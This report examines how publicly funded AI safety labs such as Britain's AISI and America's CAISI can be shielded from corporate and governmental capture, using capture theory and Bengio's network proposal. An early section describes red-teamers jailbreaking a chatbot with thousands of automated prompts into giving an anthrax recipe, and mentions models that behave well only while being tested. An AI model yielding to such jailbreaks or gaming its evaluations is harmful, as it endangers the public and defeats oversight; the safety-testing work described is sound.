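# Governing publicly funded AI safety labs so that neither companies nor governments capture them

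## What publicly funded AI safety labs are

A publicly funded AI safety lab is a research body, funded mostly by taxpayers, that studies, tests or reduces the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the systems involved are large general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, built by a few private companies. Governments began to set up such labs in 2023. In November of that year, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), at a summit at Bletchley Park. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, countries including Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar bodies.

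The United States also founded its institute in 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By November 2026 the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report calls it CAISI because nearly everything described below happened while the centre had that name.

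### What the labs do

Testing is the most visible part of the work. AISI employs a "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weak points before malicious users do. The New York Times reporter watched four of its members try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused direct requests, so the team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until the chatbot produced a recipe. The same team broke the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. AISI reports what it finds to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. According to the article, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

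Other tests measure what a model can do without restrictions. AISI built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. A government can use this result to estimate how much the models could help a criminal, but not whether they would refuse.

Besides testing, the labs research remedies. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists alignment (how reliably systems behave as their makers intend) and control (ways to oversee and contain systems that may still be somewhat misaligned). AISI also studies how far AI can sway people's opinions, whether models can copy themselves or do AI research unaided, and whether they can detect that they are being tested. That last topic matters for all the others, because tests are worthless if a model behaves well only during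 them. AISI gives away some of its tools, including Inspect, a software package for running evaluations.

The labs also advise governments. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities, AISI was the only government body outside America with access, and it released its findings six days later. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. But the labs' formal role goes no further than advice. AISI has no regulatory power, and in the United States, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI.

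### Why governments pay

The economic case for public funding starts with the difficulty of selling safety knowledge. Once someone publishes a reliable test for a dangerous ability, every developer can use it without limiting anyone else's use. Economists call such knowledge a public good.

Suppose the test costs £30 million to develop and saves each of ten AI companies £10 million in accidents, lawsuits and lost customers. The work is worth doing because the companies together would save £100 million, but a company that paid for it alone would spend £30 million to save £10 million. The ten could split the bill at £3 million each, but any one of them would do better by letting the other nine pay. These figures also leave out losses to people who are neither customers nor shareholders, such as the patients of a hospital that a cyberattack shuts down. Companies bear little of these losses,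 so even if all ten cooperated fully, they would spend too little on safety.

The public-good argument is sound but limited. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already fund some safety work, partly because a chatbot that embarrasses its customers sells badly. Companies have the least reason to fund methods that rivals could copy and research on harms to third parties. The argument also doesn't show that a government should run a laboratory, since it could meet the shortfall by funding universities.

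The case for a public lab also assumes that the tester should have no stake in the result. Sunak told the New York Times, "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." A Bloomberg columnist, writing in Mint, makes the same point in AISI's favour and adds that a government agency's findings can lead to enforcement more directly than a private evaluator's. This argument seems right about commercial conflicts of interest, but it doesn't address the government's own interests.

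The public-good argument is also weaker when labs keep their results private, because unpublished findings may still serve the government that paid for them but no longer benefit everyone. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is clearly sensible, such as withholding prompts about anthrax. In the United States, Transformer reports, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026.

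### Four kinds of lab

Most existing labs are units inside government. AISI is the standard example. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* report describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so like any other part of a ministry, it has no separate legal existence. This arrangement gives researchers and ministers direct access to each other, and it gives researchers direct access to the intelligence agencies.

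A state-funded charity or non-profit is a separate legal person with its own trustees or directors, funded largely by public money. There are few pure examples in AI safety. The nearest American case is MITRE, a non-profit that operates research centres for the federal government and has an agreement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for new AI centres. These centres work on applied science and technology in general, so they are more useful as examples of the legal form than of a working safety lab.

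A grant programme pays researchers at their existing institutions instead of running its own laboratory. The funder picks topics and invites applications. AISI's Challenge Fund, for example, has £5 million to award, with up to £200,000 for each project, and AISI says its grant-making totals more than £15 million. A grant programme is cheap to start and draws on people who would never join the civil service. It is poorly suited to testing unreleased models, because a company that trusts one government team with a model may not trust forty university departments with it.

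No international lab exists yet, but several authors have proposed one that many states would fund and govern together, usually modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The public-good argument gives this idea some support, since a country that pays for safety research also benefits its neighbours, so each can wait for another to pay.

The kinds overlap in practice. AISI is a government unit that also runs grant programmes, and Singapore placed its institute in a university.

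### Existing labs and their budgets

| Lab | Founded | Legal form | Host body | Latest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute (AISI) | 2023 | Directorate of a ministry | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | About £66 million a year |
| US: CAISI, now CAISSI | 2023 | Office inside a federal agency | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $10 million (fiscal 2026) |
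| Germany: German AI Security Institute | Decision taken in 2026 | – | – | – |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Office inside a ministry | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years (2024) |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Unit of a state agency | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | University research centre | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the whole centre (2022) |
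| EU: AI Office (for comparison) | 2024 | Part of the European Commission | Directorate-General for communications networks and technology | €46.5 million at launch |

The Canadian, Singaporean and European figures come from launch announcements and may be out of date. Germany's row is mostly empty because The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* reported little beyond the decision itself. Bitkom, the German IT industry association, wants the new body to follow the British model as closely as possible. The table includes the EU's AI Office only for contrast, since it is a regulator that enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models and also does some testing.

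The British and American figures are the ones used most in public debate, and both are accurate, with qualifications. AISI itself gives a figure of £66 million per financial year. Civil Service World reported that it received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departmental budgets several years ahead. The two figures are consistent, since £240 million would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year. The New York Times's figure of £360 million is a total and doesn't show the amount for any one year.

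HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and ITPro confirmed this after the Chancellor's speech in *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). The Treasury did not state the period the money covers. It would add £40 million a year if spread over three years, or nearly triple the budget if spent in one.

CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026 is $10 million, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That figure is a ceiling, since the wording that Congress attached to the spending bill, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "up to $10,000,000" out of at least $55 million for AI work across NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the current figure at $11.0 million and sets out a request to raise it to $28.0 million in fiscal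 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Congress has not yet appropriated any of these increases. The Senate's version of the 2027 spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November 2026.

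The British institute's £66 million is about $88 million at the New York Times's exchange rate, nearly nine times CAISI's allocation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives a roughly consistent figure, with CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer's "almost six times" looks too low, and may come from dividing pounds by dollars.

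Both budgets are tiny compared with what the companies spend. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it was on track to put about $80 billion into AI data centres in a single financial year, and spending of this kind has risen since. At that rate, the company spends the equivalent of CAISI's annual allocation in a little over an hour and AISI's in under ten. The comparison is a bit unfair because testing a model costs far less than building one, but it suggests how easily companies can outbid the labs for researchers and computing time.

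### Who can steer a lab

Five parties influence how a publicly funded AI safety lab is run. Such influence is normal in any public body, but it can lead to capture, which is the lasting diversion of the body from its public purpose towards the interests of someone with power over it.

The funder decides how much money a lab gets and, very often, what it is for. In their slides, Gates and Szakal justify the extra $17 million for CAISI partly by "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", alongside testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. A centre funded on those terms will find it easier to report flaws in Chinese models than in American ones.

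A board can protect a director from the funder or press the funder's wishes on the director. Much depends on whether the board has the power to make decisions. AISI has a chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and an advisory board that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An advisory board can warn ministers and embarrass them, but they can ignore its advice.

The director chooses projects and people from day to day, so the power to appoint and dismiss directors matters as much as control over funding. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer reported that this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since.

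The host state is the country where the lab is located and whose laws apply to it. It controls secrecy rules, work permits and the police. For a national lab, the host state and the funder are the same government, and the formal chain of command may matter less than closeness to political leaders. CAISI is formally part of the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An international lab would separate the roles of host and funder, since dozens of states might fund it but only the host could send inspectors.

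Finally, companies supply the labs with models and computing. Developers voluntarily let AISI test unreleased systems, but AISI's researchers do not learn how the companies trained the top models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page likewise describes voluntary agreements with developers, and calls the centre the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. A company that disliked a lab's findings could hinder its work without making threats, for example by answering emails slowly before the next release.

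Labs can also depend on companies for computing power, but a government can end that dependence by paying for its own machines. AISI has priority access to public machines worth more than £1.5 billion, so it does not have to ask a company for processing time. By contrast, companies have offered much of the support for Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is to use AI to detect biological threats. The Treasury is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

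## What capture means and how to recognise it

The credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab may give them some influence over it. Whether that influence could amount to capture depends on how capture is defined, and people tend to call any public body captured when they dislike its decisions. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have been trying to define the term since the 1970s. Nearly all of them had regulators in mind, such as the agencies that license airlines or supervise banks, so their definitions need some changes to fit a laboratory.

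### Who gained, and who meant it

The modern idea of capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler. His 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. A government can keep an industry's rivals out by force of law, which no company can do for itself. In one of Stigler's examples, American railways were losing freight to lorries by the early 1930s, and every state limited the size and weight of lorries. He found tighter limits in states where the average rail journey was short, which is where lorries competed best. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

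Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, although almost everyone now cites it for that idea. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online magazine based at the University of Chicago, puts overclaiming first among five core weaknesses it finds in the article.

The trouble is that Stigler worked backwards, from who gained by a rule to what the rule was for. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that an industry can gain by accident, by an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public happens to suit the industry too. They reserve the word for regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone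 who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough for someone else to show that they are wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest.
3. Show that the special interest meant this to happen, acted to bring it about, and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

This test is very demanding. The Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the best American example of a captured agency. By Stigler's account, it let in no new trunk airlines between 1938 and 1971. Yet Carpenter and Moss think that even there the proof of intent and action is incomplete. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but defend it because they believe false accusations are currently far more common, and because people who make them often then demand that the government abolish the agency.

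Evidence of capture rarely justifies abolishing an agency, because capture comes in degrees. A weakly captured agency does less good than it should but is still better for the public than no agency, while a strongly captured one does net harm. In the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter suggest that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that strong capture is much rarer. Whether an AI safety lab's capture is weak or strong might depend on how much people trust the lab. If it overlooks some flaws in one company's system, its other findings are still useful. But if hospitals buy that system because the lab gave no warning, they might have been safer without the lab.

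Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets weaker rules or laxer enforcement. Stigler's industries instead wanted rules that shut out competitors. Corrosive capture is the more likely danger for a lab. A lab grants no licences, so it has little to offer a company that wants to exclude rivals, but it can drop a test or tone down a report.

### Capture without a bargain

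Capture can happen without bribery. The legal scholar James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators can come to favour an industry because of how they see the people in it. According to ProMarket's summary, officials are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they regard as part of their own group, and the perceived status of those people also matters. Social contact with friends and former colleagues has some of the same effect.

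Kwak's opening example shows why such influence is hard to prove. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was pending, the federal agency that supervised national banks proposed a rule classing late fees as interest. Under federal law, that meant Citibank had to obey only the rules of South Dakota, where it had put its card business because the state's laws were favourable. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency and Citibank won. The rule looks like a favour to a bank, but one can also argue that sparing banks from fifty sets of state rules makes credit cheaper for everyone, and some officials surely believed it.

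Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the hard part of the work was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology", meaning officials who act on their own views about the world. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them, and that data on social ties are scarce. Carpenter and Moss make no allowance for this difficulty, and count a shift in intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and companies deliberately produced it for their own gain.

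AI safety labs are vulnerable to capture because they recruit from a small pool of specialists who read the same papers. Many of them have worked at the companies or have friends there. A researcher from this pool might play down a risk because everyone she respects does so, or because she has looked at the evidence and thinks the risk is small, and her report would read the same either way.

### From regulators to labs, and from companies to states

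*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". That surely includes a state-funded lab. But the definition is too broad to be much use, because it also covers a company that writes in to correct an error.

For labs, it is better to keep the structure of Carpenter and Moss's definition but change what the influence acts on. A regulator makes and enforces rules, whereas a lab chooses which systems and dangers to study, designs tests, words its findings, and decides when to release them and to whom. A company or ministry could distort any of this work. If the distortion lasts and serves the interest of that company or ministry, it meets the earlier definition of capture.

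That definition leaves out intent, which Carpenter and Moss's includes. They were judging accusations about the past, where intent matters because it would be unfair to blame a company for capturing a lab without evidence that it tried. But a lab that quietly avoids awkward subjects fails the public whether or not anyone planned it, so the people designing a lab have reason to guard against unplanned drift as well as deliberate attempts at capture.

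The other change is that the party need not be a company. Stigler wrote of an industry "(or other group of like-minded people)" using the state for its own purposes, and Carpenter and Moss say that "interest" could replace "industry" in their definition, giving trade unions as an example. One argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) against a central AI regulator is that teachers, lawyers, doctors, media companies and many others stand to lose from AI and might try to sway the regulator.

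The usual theory of capture is hard to apply to governments, because it treats capture as an agency's betrayal of the government it is supposed to serve. On that view, a government can't capture its own lab. National capture makes sense only if the lab has some purpose apart from what ministers currently want. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes taking the public interest from statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. A lab's purpose could similarly be taken from its founding law, charter or treaty. AISI is a directorate of a ministry, and a body of that kind may have no such document, which would make it hard to say what national capture of it would mean.

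### What to rule out first

Ministers who openly give a lab new priorities and answer to voters for it are usually exercising democratic control. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elected channels is less likely to count as capture than deregulation an agency starts by itself, because voters have had some say.

Working closely with companies isn't capture either. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) says that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, especially where it brings expertise that officials lack. When AISI's red team breaks a chatbot's safeguards and tells the developer how, the developer benefits, and so does everyone the repaired safeguards protect.

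A lab may also just be bad at its job. Wei and colleagues don't count policy failures as capture if companies played no part in them, and the pattern of errors can help identify such failures. An incompetent lab should miss flaws in every company's models at roughly the same rate. If it misses far more in the models of the company that supplies its computing power, the difference needs explaining.

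The remaining difficulty is Kwak's problem of telling capture from honest agreement. A lab might honestly conclude that a model is safe enough to release, which is also what the developer wanted. Outsiders can check whether the lab set its pass mark before it saw the results and whether it applied the same mark to other developers. It is also a sign of capture if a lab's view changes when a company's interests change but the evidence doesn't. Outsiders can make these checks if the lab publishes its methods, but a lab that keeps everything private will find it hard to show that it has done nothing wrong.

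### The price of silence

In economics, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) gives a more exact account of deliberate capture, treating it as a problem of hidden information. The government relies on an agency to tell it about a firm. If the agency learns something the firm wants kept quiet, the firm can try to buy the agency's silence. Knowing this, the government can arrange the agency's incentives so that buying its silence isn't worthwhile.

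This simplified example uses invented figures. A lab discovers that a company's new model gives dangerous help with pathogens. If the lab reports this, the company will lose £100 million through cancelled contracts and delays. The company can't give the lab's staff cash, so it offers favours it can disguise, such as well-paid jobs later on. Because of the disguise, each £1 of benefit to the staff costs the company £2. The company will spend no more than the £100 million it stands to lose, so it can offer at most £50 million of benefit. If honest reporting is worth at least that much to the staff, the company can't gain by buying their silence.

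That £50 million includes not only salary but also reputation, future careers, fear of exposure and conscience, all expressed in money for the calculation. It still comes to £500,000 each for a team of 100, which is a lot for civil-service pay and a sense of duty to provide.

Now suppose that five labs could each make the same discovery and report it. The company must silence all of them, because one report is enough to cause the loss. If honest reporting is worth £10 million to each lab's staff, matching it costs the company £20 million per lab and £100 million in total, so it gains nothing. The threshold has fallen from £50 million to £10 million a lab, or £100,000 a person. In general, with n labs and a cost of c pounds for each £1 of favours, silence isn't worth buying if honest reporting is worth at least

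L ÷ (c × n)

to the staff of each lab. Yoshua Bengio is among those who have proposed several labs instead of one, and this arithmetic gives his proposal some support.

A government can also lower the threshold by raising c or reducing L. Disclosure rules that make favours harder to hide might raise c from £2 to £4, which would halve the threshold for a single lab to £25 million. Laffont and Tirole find that the organisational response to the threat of capture is to reduce what interest groups have at stake, which here means reducing L. AISI's practice of reporting flaws to the developer probably does this, because news of a repaired flaw does less commercial damage. If it cut L to £40 million, with c still at £2, the threshold for one lab would be £20 million.

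But the five-lab result depends on each lab deciding independently whether to publish. If one ministry funds all five and can stop them from publishing, the company needs to win over only the ministry. The threshold then returns to £50 million and applies to the ministry's officials. If three of the five share a funder like this, the company must win over that funder and the other two labs, and the threshold is about £17 million for each.

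A shared supplier of model access is worse. Suppose honest reporting is worth £12 million to each lab's staff, which is above the £10 million threshold, but continued access to the company's unreleased models is worth £15 million to them. The company makes it known that critical labs will lose access. All five labs keep quiet, so the company never has to carry out the threat and spends nothing. This is the normal situation with unreleased models, because only the developer can provide access to them. For findings that depend on such access, five labs may give little more protection than one.

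The figure of £2 for £1 is also uncertain, because Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort show that the cost of a secret deal can depend on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervisor's information is and how much the supervisor dislikes risk. A deal with a nervous official on a temporary contract may therefore cost a different amount from one with a famous professor. A companion paper by Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, compares two ways of regulating a firm's prices, and the choice between them depends on how wasteful collusion is and how effective watchdogs are. If a campaign group can examine a lab's work, the company would have to deal with that group too.

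Companies may be able to capture a lab without offering its staff money or jobs. *A Theory of Soft Capture* describes the empirical evidence for monetary corruption and revolving doors as "scarce and inconclusive", and instead proposes a model based on information, in which a firm can produce information itself and the regulator passes it on. A lab that relied on a company's own test logs could report them sincerely and still mislead the government. Five labs with the same logs would make the same mistake, however honest or well paid their staff were.

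### Three test cases

Suppose a lab was set up to study the dangers that advanced AI poses to the public, but ministers order it to test only foreign models. If the public mostly uses domestic models, the order moves the lab away from its purpose, and a written order makes it clear who caused the change. The change is national capture if the order stays in force and the ministers' aim is to help the national industry. It may also be commercial capture if domestic companies lobbied for the order.

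Ministers might have a good reason for a lab to test only foreign models. Another agency might already test the domestic ones, for example, and outsiders could check whether it does. Parliament might also have created the lab specifically to examine foreign systems, in which case the lab would be doing its job. If the lab has been captured, the capture is probably weak, because tests of foreign models still have some value. It becomes strong if people take the lab's silence about domestic models as reassurance.

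In the second case, a lab softens a report to keep its access to a company's models. If the company threatened to withdraw access, the case meets the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test, because they count both threats and rewards as mechanisms of capture. I suspect that more often the company would make no threat.

The director would simply remember that the next release was six weeks away. The company has done nothing, so under the definition that requires intent it has captured no one, although the public still gets a misleading report. Under the definition that doesn't require intent, this is capture if it becomes a habit. One softened report doesn't establish a habit, and the company may have shown that the draft was wrong. The drafts and the lab's correspondence would help settle whether this was capture, as would a comparison with reports on companies that the lab doesn't need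 access from.

The third case is a new government that lawfully changes a lab's priorities, say from studying bias in hiring software to studying cyberattacks. British ministers did something similar in 2025 when they pressed the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to focus on defence. If the government announces the change, stays within the lab's founding law or amends it through parliament, and accepts the political consequences, the change counts as democratic direction, even if the new priorities are foolish.

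A lawful change to a lab's mandate can still be a sign of capture. The lorry limits Stigler studied were laws, and Carpenter and Moss accept that an interest can capture a legislature as well as an agency. If a company drafted the lab's new mandate to keep its own products out of scope, that would still be a problem even if parliament voted for it. In an international lab, a change of government in one member state wouldn't give that state the authority to change the mandate, because the other members' voters had no part in choosing the new government.

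### Evidence from AI policy

Most of the evidence on capture in AI concerns policy in general, so it bears only indirectly on publicly funded labs. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most worked in American universities, research organisations and think tanks, while two were from government and four were from Britain and the EU. The researchers contacted nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. The table gives the six most common answers, with an example of how each might affect a lab.

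| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | How it might reach a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies promote the tests and risks that suit them |
| Advocacy | 13 | Executives meet the lab's director or ministers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund the outside researchers on whom the lab relies |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of how they trained a model |
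| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Staff defer to famous engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Journalists repeat a company's account of the lab's findings |

Stigler's theory implies that big companies would seek heavy regulation that small ones couldn't afford. Most interviewees instead feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. The interviewees also proposed 14 public goals for regulation, though preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. This range of goals makes the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test hard to apply, because people who can't agree on the public interest will also disagree about when someone has defeated it.

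Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, which limits what can be inferred from the table. Its figures count how often experts considered a channel important, not how often it worked, and the sample was small and not random.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined news articles published around major international AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture. They counted 249 instances, and influence over how people talk and think about AI was among the most common kinds. Appeals to the national interest and the claim that regulation stifles innovation were among the arguments that companies and governments used most often to justify capture.

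This is good evidence that companies try to influence AI policy in many ways and that governments often help them, but it is weaker evidence of capture in the strict sense. A news article can show that an executive lobbied a minister, but it seldom shows what the minister would otherwise have done. The appeals to national interest still suggest that commercial and national capture can support each other, since a government that sees its AI companies as national champions has its own reasons to want a friendly lab.

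### Does a lack of power protect a lab?

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) surveyed the institutes that existed by August 2024. It grouped the British, American and Japanese ones as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that focused on advanced AI, put safety tests at the centre of their work and had no regulatory powers. On capture, it suggests that institutes should be transparent and stick to research, standards and cooperation. Institutes can work with companies more easily if other agencies do the regulating. From this, one could easily go on to claim that an institute without power is less exposed to capture.

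This claim is partly right. A lab that can't fine a company or block a release can do that company less harm, so the loss, L, should be smaller. If the lack of these powers cut L from £100 million to £30 million, the threshold for one lab would fall from £50 million to £15 million. But L also depends on how others respond, because a damning report can still drive away a company's customers or prompt a regulator to act.

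The lab is also weaker than a regulator with a legal right to inspect models, because it relies on goodwill and has to worry about losing access. The company loses just as little by threatening to withdraw that access when L is £30 million. A lab that can't demand documents will also know less than one that can, and *Law Proofing the Future* lists information asymmetry, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, among the conditions that make capture more likely.

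Araujo and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They report the worry that voluntary cooperation through the institutes might make governments less willing to regulate effectively, and they point out that one agency with both expertise and legal powers might write better rules. The first concern is old. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission. It "satisfies the popular clamor" for supervision, he wrote, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss rightly warn that Olney's prediction doesn't prove the commission behaved that way. Still, his reasoning gives a company a motive to welcome a powerless lab, and even to praise it, without ever interfering in its work.

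So the claim holds for one narrow kind of capture, in which a company pays to avoid a penalty that the lab could impose. It is probably wrong about capture through access and information, which are the more likely routes for a research lab. It also doesn't apply to national capture, since ministers can tell a lab what to test even if the lab has no power over companies.

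## The argument for public money without government control

A lab could escape ministers' orders by taking money from companies instead, but it would then have to worry about what the companies want. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) argued in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, that governments should provide most of the funding for a group of labs that no government controls. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems.

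His concern is with "rogue AIs", powerful systems that try to carry out harmful goals, whether or not any human intended the harm. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Regulation will not prevent every rogue AI, so someone should research defences.
2. A for-profit company that did this research would face a conflict between safety and revenue.
3. A single government that controlled the research might use it to seek military, economic or political dominance.
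4. A single lab would be a single point of failure.

The argument's conclusion is that several non-profit labs should do the research, with a multilateral umbrella organisation coordinating them. Governments should provide most of the money, but no government should control any of the labs.

This argument arrives at a network of independent labs by ruling out companies, single governments and single labs. Its four premises are mostly plausible, but the network raises harder questions. Even if all four premises are true, it could have faults as bad as those of the arrangements it replaces.

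### Defence as well as regulation

Bengio expects regulation to have gaps. Some countries will have weak rules or none. Competition may lead companies and armies to skimp on safety. Terrorists will ignore the rules, and careless people will break them by accident. Nobody yet knows the best way to measure or reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so the rules may also be wrong or come too late.

He adds that even the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe is unacceptable. The premise doesn't depend on this claim, which taken literally would commit governments to paying for defences against almost everything. Bengio (2024), in *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, cites a survey of nearly 3,000 researchers who had published machine-learning papers. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.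 These are guesses, and people who build a technology aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects, but even a 1% risk would justify some spending on defence.

The labs Bengio proposes would build very powerful AI systems for defence, whereas AISI mainly tests other people's. He thinks that people facing an enemy smarter than humans will need help that is also smarter than humans. He imagines armies of automated trolls that study their targets online before trying to change their politics, and cyberattacks that use millions of viruses at once.

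One objection is that defensive research could feed the race it is supposed to guard against. A lab can't stay ahead of rogue AIs without advancing the technology, and its advances could spread through theft, leaks or staff who take jobs elsewhere. Bengio responds that the labs should keep their defences and any advances in AI capabilities secret, and that their rules should forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. Secrecy makes copying harder, but it also increases suspicion. A rival state that learns of a secret project to build superhuman AI has only the owners' word that the project is defensive, so it may speed up its own work as a precaution.

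In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers people who doubt the risks by appealing to the precautionary principle, which treats uncertainty about grave harm as a reason for caution. That principle also counts against building powerful defensive systems, though it would do so less strongly if the labs built only systems that answer questions and can't act on their own. Bengio later took an approach close to this.

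### Companies, non-profits and unelected scientists

Bengio's first objection to companies is that their investors expect revenue to rise and will push for a larger market share. A company would also hesitate to share important discoveries with competitors. His best example is an AI system that can't act autonomously. It would be safer than one that can, but would have far fewer commercial uses, so a company would have good reason to build the riskier kind.

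A non-profit can end up with the same incentives if it runs short of money. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* recounts how OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit lab meant as a check on Google. It couldn't raise the billions it needed to train its models, so it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit. In 2025 it planned to remove the limit by turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Bengio would replace the investors with taxpayers, who don't expect a financial return. This solves the problem only if taxpayers keep paying, and OpenAI's history suggests a lab at the frontier of AI could cost billions.

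Removing the shareholders also leaves open who would hold the scientists to account. The director of a lab with superhuman AI might be more powerful than most ministers, and voters couldn't remove her. Bengio warns that if only a few labs are allowed to work with the most dangerous systems, the people who control those labs could threaten democracy. *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, his short summary of the plan, calls for governance with an international and democratic mandate. Presumably the scientists would run the research and elected governments would jointly set its limits.

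On this reading, a lab would be independent of each government but not of all of them acting together, which is probably the right arrangement. Central bankers are also unelected, but parliaments give central banks a limited job and can change it by law. The weakness is that several governments must agree before they can act, so if they are deadlocked, the lab will in practice answer to its director.

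### A single government or a bloc

In the essay, Bengio points out that a government could use advances in AI against other countries or against its own political opponents, for example through surveillance. If one democratic country held the most advanced AI and then lost its democracy, everyone else would be in danger too. He therefore wants democratic countries to negotiate the funding together, so that they can agree not to pursue dominance.

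But a coalition of democracies has interests of its own. Its members could sincerely promise not to dominate one another and still hope to dominate China. In August 2023, shortly before the essay came out, Bengio described the plan to a working group of the committee that advises the US government on AI. Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, suggested that the members might be the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The Chinese and Russian governments would see this network as something close to a military alliance that funds research. The United States would also be far larger than the other members.

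Bengio replies that authoritarian governments would make worse partners, because dictators tend to be overconfident and care most about keeping power. He also replies that outsiders should benefit too. He wants the umbrella organisation to work with a globally representative body, perhaps linked to the United Nations, and expects the network to share some of its safety methods with every country. In his statement to the American committee, he put talks with China ahead of everything else. The two countries would agree on standards for managing AI risks and promise not to use powerful AI to attack each other or destabilise each other's governments and economies.

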